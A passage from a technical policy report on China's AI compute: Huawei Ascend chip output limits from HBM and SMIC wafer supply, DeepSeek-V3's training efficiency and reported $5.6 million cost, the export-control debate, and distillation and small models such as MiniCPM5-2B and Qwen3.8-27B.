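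Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM. That HBM capacity would be 18 times what Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. Some forecasts of China's total DRAM capacity are closer to 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million H100-equivalents if nothing else changed. Epoch AI also had to guess the speed of the Ascend 980, and its guess implies 8 PFLOPS in FP8. Huawei has since announced 7.2.

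### Other estimates

Analysts disagree even about how many chips Huawei made in 2025. The US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000, while Patel and colleagues expected Huawei alone to make 805,000, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

| Estimate for 2026 | Date | Huawei's processors | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | CXMT makes about 2 million stacks |
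| SemiAnalysis, unlimited HBM | September 2025 | over 5 million | SMIC's capacity is the only limit |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million | High end of public estimates, plus growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million | Double the median case |
| Epoch AI, all sources | 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei uses every available kind of memory |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI largely agree on how many processors Chinese HBM can equip, with one estimating 250,000 to 300,000 and the other 240,000. The estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts. Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million by adding the 950PR, leftover stock and smuggled memory. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no further smuggling. Its two scenarios suggest that Huawei could have made about 17 times as many processors with unlimited memory,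 which gives a rough idea of how much the HBM controls limited its production.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from published production estimates and does not model memory supply. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026. Huawei's chips that year then have under 3% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in the median case and about 4% in the high case. The figure falls to 1% or 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, but his high case is favorable to Huawei and is still close to Epoch AI's estimate.

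Bernstein is much more optimistic about China. In a report apparently from 2025, it forecast that Chinese companies would supply 55% of the country's AI chip market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and said the shortage could be over by then. It thought chip factories and advanced packaging, rather than HBM, were the main bottlenecks in 2025, and China was expanding both quickly. In another forecast, reported by Aigazine, Bernstein expected Chinese output to reach $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than Chinese demand of $88 billion.

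Bernstein's forecast measures sales in dollars, so it is compatible with a very small share of world computing power. At Huawei's September 2026 asking price for the 950DT, $91 billion would buy about 2.4 million of the chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Chips in 2028 will be faster, so the same money should buy more computing power. But higher prices increase the dollar value of China's output without adding computing power.

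### SMIC's capacity

Some observers see SMIC's capacity as the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe many chip designers competing for a small supply of advanced wafers. Estimates of that supply vary widely. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class wafers at less than 20,000 a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). SemiAnalysis had forecast 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

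A rough calculation suggests that even the lower figure is enough for Huawei's AI chips. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 45% of the dies work, which gives about 31 working Ascend 950s per wafer. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then take about 2,900 wafers a month. If only 20% of the dies worked, it would take about 6,400.

Huawei also needs wafers for its phone chips. At the yield Epoch AI assumes for these chips, making 40 million a year would take around 9,200 wafers a month. If Nikkei is right, Huawei's phone chips and AI processors could together use more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, leaving other designers to share the rest. Huawei can make fewer phone chips to free wafers for AI processors, so memory can limit its AI output even while SMIC's capacity limits smaller companies.

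SMIC is in a strong position to raise prices. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter. That figure covers all of SMIC's production, most of it on older processes, so it is weak evidence of how fully the 7 nm lines are used. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that when co-chief executive Zhao Haijun explained the third quarter's record revenue, the AI-related products he named were mainly supporting parts such as controllers and specialty memory.

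China plans to expand quickly, to 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei's sources. But Zhao told investors on a call that SMIC can't yet use some of the machines it has bought because it lacks the equipment that goes with them, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC.

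More capacity could come from plants built specifically for Huawei. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that one would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, and that together they could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines. It is unclear who owns them, and Huawei denied planning a factory of its own.

### Prices and demand

Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet even Chinese demand and therefore had no plans for a full international launch, according to Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

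Huawei has also raised its prices. The Straits Times reports a 60% increase for the 950DT and says Huawei blamed a shortage of components. Elonce's *Fabricantes chinos aumentaron hasta 50% el precio de los chips*, which draws on Reuters, reports an increase of 20% to 50% over quotes from less than two months earlier, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). It attributes the increases mainly to HBM, which Chinese buyers now often get through unofficial channels at several times the price paid elsewhere. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, even though it probably contains no HBM, so strong demand or a wider memory shortage must also be raising prices.

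The 950DT's new price of $37,000 weakens the case for it as a cheap chip for generating text, since Epoch AI had assumed $20,000. If Nvidia's B300 still costs $40,000, the 950DT offers little more than half as much memory bandwidth per dollar. But Chinese companies cannot legally import the B300, so many will pay Huawei's price.

Huawei's expected revenue raises some doubt about the figure of 1.5 million processors. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At the price from the start of the year, 750,000 950PRs would bring in about $6.7 billion. That would leave only about $7,000 for each of the other 750,000 processors, less than the price of a 950PR, even though they have faster memory. Huawei may have expected to sell fewer chips, or it may keep many for its own cloud service.

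### Other Chinese designers

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors in China in 2025, and Nvidia delivered about 2.2 million, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. If Huawei made about 800,000, other Chinese designers supplied roughly half of the 1.65 million. Cambricon, one of the largest, aims for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that it depends on the same scarce wafers and memory as Huawei. Because CXMT has already sent HBM3E samples to several designers, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

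The other designers add less computing power than one would expect from their numbers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. On that basis, all Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, still less than 5% of Nvidia's output. The H200s held up in Hong Kong in November had more than half as much computing power as this Chinese total.

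China lags much less in the number of AI chips already installed, because its companies bought Nvidia chips for years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million at the end of 2025 and the US would have 14.3 million, though the US's chips are faster on average.

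## DeepSeek-V3 and the dispute over cheap training

A shortage of chips matters less if a developer can build an equally capable model with less computation. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that seemed to show how much computation could be saved. DeepSeek had trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s at a stated cost of $5.6 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best American models of the time.

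The public reacted a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and Defense One (2025) put the sell-off among major AI companies at more than $1 trillion. Many people concluded that efficient methods could make up for the chips China could not buy.

### Less arithmetic and less memory per token

Like R1, V3 is an MoE model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, puts the computation needed to train V3 at 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a smaller dense model, needs only 394 billion, about 1.6 times as many as V3.

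An MoE model wastes computing power if its router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips holding those experts are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong one makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only how often the router picks it. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

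V3 also needs far less memory for its KV cache. Each layer of the model has 128 attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones. In a conventional design, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers per token and layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list of 512 numbers for all the heads, plus 64 numbers that carry information about the token's position. The model works out the keys and values from these when it needs them. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes up:

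(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

The conventional design would take about 4 megabytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves space by sharing keys and values among groups of heads, uses 516 kilobytes. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 9 gigabytes and Llama's takes up 66. The smaller cache mostly lowers the cost of decoding and contributes little to the low cost of training.

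DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that doubles the H800's peak speed. The format covers only a narrow range of values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit. If a group contains one extremely large number, the small ones lose most of their precision. DeepSeek therefore kept the groups small, with a separate scale factor for every 128 activations (the intermediate results) and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters.

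The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products. This caused errors of up to almost 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to more precise 32-bit registers after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, in higher precision. In trials with two smaller models, the prediction error in training stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

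### Training with slower links

Nvidia cut the bandwidth of each chip's links to others in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, counting both directions. The H800 has 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Data for other servers goes through network cards, which carry 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

These limits matter a lot for V3 because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without countermeasures, moving tokens between chips would have taken about as long as the computation.

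DeepSeek reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and faster links inside the server pass it to the chips that hold its experts. These links are 3.2 times as fast as the network, so they can deliver a token to about three experts in each server without causing a delay.

A scheduling method called DualPipe keeps most of the remaining traffic from delaying computation. DeepSeek split the model into 16 successive stages and placed them on different chips. DualPipe feeds small batches into this pipeline from both ends, so each chip can compute on one batch while data from another is in transit. The method requires the chips to store two copies of the parameters, and DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 cores on each chip to communication. According to Zhao and colleagues, gaps in the pipeline still took up about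 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step.

DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual matrix operations between chips during training, which would have needed faster links. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that the H800 performed about as well as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

### How hard the chips worked

By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took:

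6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 hours for this stage, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion useful operations a second, 35% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

Zhao and colleagues give a slightly higher utilization of 38.9%. The difference comes from the attention computations, which the rule of thumb leaves out. With their figure of 250 billion operations per token, instead of 222 billion, the reported hours give 39%. (Their paper also lists 43.7%, which counts comparisons with later tokens that the model never needs.)

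Both figures use the 16-bit peak, although V3 did most of its multiplications in FP8. Utilization was below 20% when measured against the H800's FP8 peak. V3's low cost therefore came more from needing few operations per token than from using the chips unusually fully.

The reported hours also appear to be calculated rather than logged. DeepSeek says training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and its total of 2.664 million is exactly that rate multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. At the training speed that Zhao and colleagues measured, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, which also matches the reported total and leaves almost no time for breakdowns. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, but it does not say how much time it lost to hardware failures. The true total is probably somewhat higher, but not by enough to change the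 argument.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek arrived at its cost by multiplying the chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (instruction following and similar skills) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

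The report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design and data. Heim and Huang say it also leaves out the costs of staff, data and infrastructure. During post-training, V3 learned from the answers of an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours reported for that stage are almost certainly too few to include training that model.

Buying the chips costs far more than renting them for two months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's US competitor Anthropic, discusses reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and values them at about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost about $41 million. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips as fast as the H800, all of V3's reported training would have occupied them for only about 56 hours.

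The figure of 50,000 chips comes from SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000. Both accounts could be true, since the 50,000 chips reportedly included many H20s, which are poor for training. Either way, $5.6 million is a plausible price for one training run but a very poor guide to the cost of building a company that can do it.

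The figure also led to unfair comparisons with American companies. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that American executives who cite costs of hundreds of millions of dollars are probably including hardware, staff and research. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. On that basis, DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth as much as Anthropic's, which is impressive but far from the factor of hundreds that some headlines implied.

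### What R1 added

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Lawfare reported that R1 matched or came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters and much of its method, along with smaller distilled versions.

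Just Security notes that DeepSeek charged about 4% of o1's price. That difference in price doesn't measure the difference in cost, because o1's price presumably included a substantial profit margin.

Amodei considers R1 less of an engineering achievement than V3. He argues that in early 2025 all developers were spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. He expected this to change quickly as the leading companies moved to budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars.

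R1 also created new demand for computing power. A reasoning model writes far more tokens per answer and must generate many practice answers during training. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these answers a critical bottleneck. Heim and Huang say that R1's development took significant computing power for experiments and synthetic data, which the $5.6 million does not include.

### Did the controls fail, or force DeepSeek to invent?

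RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* describes how many commentators believed at the time that US export controls had failed and had simply fueled innovation in China. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of the US research organization RAND argued more narrowly that the limits on chips had pushed companies such as DeepSeek to optimize, which lowered the cost of training and running models. RAND's *Policy Currents* summarizes their argument.

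V3 is weak evidence that the present controls failed, because DeepSeek trained it on chips it could buy legally. RUSI points out that the H800s dated from before October 2023, when the US extended its rules to cover them. V3 does show that the original 2022 rule was badly designed, but the US had already replaced that rule before the model came out. Heim and Huang argue that hardware controls take effect slowly, because existing data centers keep working and the shortage appears only when companies need to expand or upgrade them.

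The claim that export controls forced DeepSeek to innovate is partly right. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided splitting matrix operations because of the H800's limited links, and that they designed the router around the difference in speed between links inside a server and links between servers. But that difference isn't specific to the H800. An H100 has even faster links inside its server, so with the same network cards, the difference would be greater. American developers of MoE models can use the same router design.

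The controls explain the compressed attention memory less well. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, founder Liang Wenfeng said the idea came from a researcher who had studied how attention methods were evolving and wanted to design an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. Liang did say the company studied new model structures to get more ability from limited resources, but any developer that wants to offer low prices has a similar motive. DeepSeek had already started a price war in China in May 2024 with V2, which used the same method.

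Amodei rejects the idea that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, saying that the company had plenty of chips and very talented engineers. Heim and Huang go further, suggesting that its efficiency may have depended on having many chips. Finding methods that save computation takes a great deal of trial and error, and DeepSeek had access to a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. If they are right, a tighter chip shortage would lead to fewer such methods. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built without the controls, so the evidence does not show how much the controls contributed.

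### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei argues that V3 was at best in line with the normal fall in training costs. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the best American models, which he treats as another factor of two in cost. He therefore considers it "totally normal" for such a model to cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier.

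The result depends on how fast training costs fall and on the time between the models. Just Security says that better algorithms halve training costs every eight months, or cut them by a factor of 2.8 a year. Amodei also mentions a 2020 estimate of 1.68 a year. That estimate seems to come from a study of image recognition that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites. The study found that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

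The table applies each rate to a hypothetical $30 million cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and keeps Amodei's factor of two for V3's lower ability.

| Fall in cost per year | Expected cost after 12 months | Expected cost after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019) | $9 million | $10 million |
| 2.8 times (Just Security) | $5 million | $7 million |
| 4 times (Amodei) | $4 million | $5 million |

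Amodei puts the age difference at 7 to 10 months, so the last column fits his account better. In that column, V3's $5.6 million is almost exactly on trend at his own rate, and V3 is cheaper than expected at the lower rates. His suggestion that it was probably not even on trend looks too harsh. He also had an interest in the question, both as a competitor and as a supporter of stricter controls. But all of these estimates are within a factor of two of the reported cost, so his main point still holds. V3 was a good model at a low price, and its cost was in line with a decline that had been going on for years.

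OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Pilz and colleagues, so V3 needed less than a third as much computation. Just Security estimated that by early 2025 a final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should cost around $3 million. V3 cost almost twice that, although DeepSeek was aiming at the stronger GPT-4o.

### Who gains from efficient methods

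A year before V3, Pilz and colleagues proposed a model in which a developer's budget buys a certain number of operations, and those operations produce a certain level of performance. Better hardware or algorithms then have two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance from the same budget. V3 was an example of the access effect, and American companies could expect the performance effect once they used the same methods on more chips.

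Amodei's essay illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If all developers became ten times as efficient, a $10 million model would solve 60% of the tasks, as many as a $100 million model did before, but a $100 million model would now solve 80%.

In this example both developers gain 20 percentage points, so the richer one's lead stays the same. This supports Amodei and Heim's claim that shared efficiency gains don't remove an advantage in chips. Such gains would widen the lead only if the richer developer also increased its budget faster, or if the methods worked better at large scale.

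Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as purely conceptual and discuss several conditions that would shrink the leader's advantage, including a ceiling on useful performance. In their example, another tenfold gain would let the richer developer solve all the tasks and the other developer 80%, and one more would bring both to 100%. A country that needs AI only for a fixed purpose, such as recognizing faces, will eventually have enough computing power for it. Where the value comes from beating a rival, as in cyber defense or algorithmic trading, even a small lead may still matter.

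Unequal access to the methods could also change the outcome. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power, but with methods four times as efficient, would effectively be 2.5 times behind. At the rate of progress Just Security gives, however, a fourfold advantage equals 16 months of progress. DeepSeek also shortened its own lead by publishing its methods. American companies publish very little, so Chinese developers have to rediscover much of what those companies know or learn it from leaks and people who change jobs. This exchange favors the United States, at least for published research.

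Because DeepSeek released V3's parameters, anyone can download the model and get its abilities without paying for training, but they still need chips to run it. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power for deployment. They think export controls have little effect on a single user but much more on projects that need many copies of a model at once, such as mass surveillance. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim argued that Chinese models could equal American ones on tests while the US kept a large advantage in total computing power.

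### Gains that depend on scale

Measurements of algorithmic progress normally assume that an improvement saves the same share of computation at any scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training language models of different designs with increasing amounts of computation. The most important comparison was between the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time.

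The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. The researchers estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of computation developers were using in 2017.

Such a method helps a large developer more than a small one. Suppose a company has ten times its competitor's computing power, and a new design makes the company 29 times as efficient but the competitor only 7.9 times. The company's effective advantage would grow from 10 times to about 37 times. This would support the stronger claim that efficiency multiplies an advantage in chips.

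But the same study found that other improvements made about the same relative difference at all sizes, including the change from an early transformer to a modern one and the choice between two common training algorithms, Adam and SGD. Both countries have also used transformers for years, so the gain from adopting them gives neither an advantage now. A comparison with LSTMs cannot show whether DeepSeek's own methods work better at larger scale.

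The finding does suggest caution with the annual rates in the table above. If some of the historical progress came from methods that help only in ever larger training runs, a company whose computing power stops growing should expect its costs to fall more slowly than those of its unrestricted competitors. V3 doesn't contradict this, because its training run was itself large, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The evidence so far supports the view that efficiency preserves an advantage in computing power, but the evidence that it enlarges the advantage comes from only a few methods.

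### Liang Wenfeng on the chip restrictions

DeepSeek's founder has repeatedly said that the company's main problem is a lack of chips. In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another factor of two to how much a model learns from its data. Heim and Huang cite this estimate as a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but Liang was talking about efficiency. Five months before V3, he thought China was behind in efficiency as well as short of chips.

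By 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have changed his mind about efficiency. DeepSeek met investors in May, and a transcript leaked on July 23, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Momentum Asia's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek probably has a lasting cost advantage because American companies don't have to save money and so never learn how. This is the best support for the theory of forced invention from anyone inside the company, though Liang was speaking to investors and has not confirmed the transcript.

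Liang said that the biggest difference between the two countries "lies in resources", according to minutes of the meeting quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He did not claim that lower costs had closed the gap. DeepSeek itself says that its newer V4 still trails the leading American models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

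DeepSeek is not short of money. Its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Sinocism (2026). At $2 per chip hour, that would pay for V3's reported training more than 1,300 times.

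## Small models from Qwen and MiniCPM, and distillation

Small models save both arithmetic and memory, while MoE models such as DeepSeek-V3 save only arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen team releases models with 0.8 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters. OpenBMB, a lab founded in 2022 by ModelBest and a Tsinghua University research group, specializes in very small models called MiniCPM. The smallest models run on a laptop or phone, so they need neither HBM nor a controlled chip.

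### Storing parameters in fewer bits

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also decodes faster, because the chip has less to read from memory for each token. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB a second could generate at most about 6 tokens a second with the 16-bit version and 25 with the 4-bit one.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software gives each small group of parameters its own scale factor, as DeepSeek did with FP8. If 32 parameters share one 16-bit factor, the average rises to 4.5 bits per parameter and the model's size to 4.5 GB. Developers often also keep the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. A 360-million-parameter model tested in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) takes up 0.7 GB at 16 bits and just under 0.3 GB at 4 bits.

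Very small models can run fast on a tablet. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-bit model with 300 million parameters that generates 466 tokens a second on an iPad Pro. It processes prompts almost 19 times faster, so memory speed matters for generating text even at this size.

### Longer training, pruning and distillation

A small model can make up for some of its size with longer training on better data, which takes more computing power during training but saves it during use. For example, a developer might train an 8-billion-parameter model on an extra 10 trillion tokens so that it matches a 16-billion-parameter one. The extra training takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the smaller model then saves 16 billion operations on every token it processes. The savings equal the extra training computation after 30 trillion tokens, a total that a popular service will reach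 but a rarely used model won't.

In pruning, the developer removes the parts of a large model that contribute least, then trains the rest for a while to recover the lost performance.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The simplest method is to train the student on answers generated by the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each step. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that was selected.

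Alibaba used both forms for six of its Qwen3 models, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The small models first learned from the teachers' written answers. Then they wrote their own answers, and training moved their probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. This second phase corrects the student's own mistakes. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the same approach greatly reduced the cost of Alibaba's small vision models.

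*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teacher models can improve a stronger student during the first stage of training, when the student learns from general text. In one test, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better results than one with 8 billion. The experiments used small models and at most 300 billion tokens, so the results may not carry over to commercial training runs.

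### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison between distillation and direct training. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, to train six existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

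In DeepSeek's paper on R1, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while the directly trained model solved 47.0%. The smaller model could copy ways of reasoning from R1 that it had trouble developing through its own training. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was effective and took little compute, but that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

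The comparison involved only one directly trained model, and that model had no reasoning examples to start from. OpenBMB has since combined the two methods, as *MiniCPM5-2B* describes. OpenBMB first trained a model on 400 billion tokens of reasoning and chat, then used reinforcement learning to make 16 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them back into one model. The reinforcement learning and distillation raised the model's scores by an average of 11 points in reasoning and general ability, and by 7 in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps.

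Training on the 400 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 0.2% of V3's main training, and a hundred H100s at 40% of their peak could do it in under two days. The estimate excludes the reinforcement learning, the earlier training on general text, and the compute used to produce the examples. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) lists synthetic data from larger models among the usual ingredients of small ones, so a small model can depend on a large one even if its developer never runs a formal distillation step.

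### The newest small models

MiniCPM5-2B, released on September 7, 2026, has 2.5 billion parameters. It takes up about 5 GB at 16 bits, or 1.3 GB at 4 bits. OpenBMB published much of its training data along with the model, including a filtered collection of web text, code, 500,000 examples of agentic work and more than 80,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the scores OpenBMB lists.

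| Test | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 tests | 53.9 | 28.0 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 86.5 | 29.0 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 46.4 | 5.0 | 33.6 |
| GAIA (research questions with web search) | 88.7 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 70.8 | 64.3 | 78.0 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.8 |
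| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 28.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (multi-step computer tasks) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 25.8 |

MiniCPM5-2B has the higher average but beats Qwen3.5-4B on only 20 of the 34 tests, as eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* points out. It loses on all five general knowledge tests. OpenBMB ran most of the tests itself. On the six tests for which the independent firm Artificial Analysis has scored both models, MiniCPM5-2B wins two and loses four, and the two averages are almost the same. Matching a model more than 1.5 times its size is still a good result, but the claim that MiniCPM5-2B is better overall depends on OpenBMB's own measurements.

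Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, is much more capable. It needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits or about 14 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a good home computer. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as a distilled descendant of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. The small model scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 89 times as many parameters. In Alibaba's own tests, reported in DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, it scored 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

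Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20. The old and new scores are not comparable, but the ranking changed too. On the new version, Qwen3.8-27B scores less than half as much as the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 47 according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. How close a small model comes to a large one therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests.

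A model that takes up little memory can still need a lot of arithmetic. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3.6-27B, released in April, beats the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter model at agentic coding. The older model is an MoE that uses 17 billion parameters per token, while the new one uses all 27 billion. The new model therefore needs about a fifteenth of the memory but almost 60% more arithmetic for each token. That can be a good trade for Chinese companies, which have more trouble getting fast memory than logic dies.

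Small models are also easier to move to Chinese chips. MiniCPM5-2B has a standard design, and an open-source software project led by a Beijing research institute has adapted it to nine kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast ability per parameter is growing. They define a model's capability density as:

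density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / the model's actual parameters

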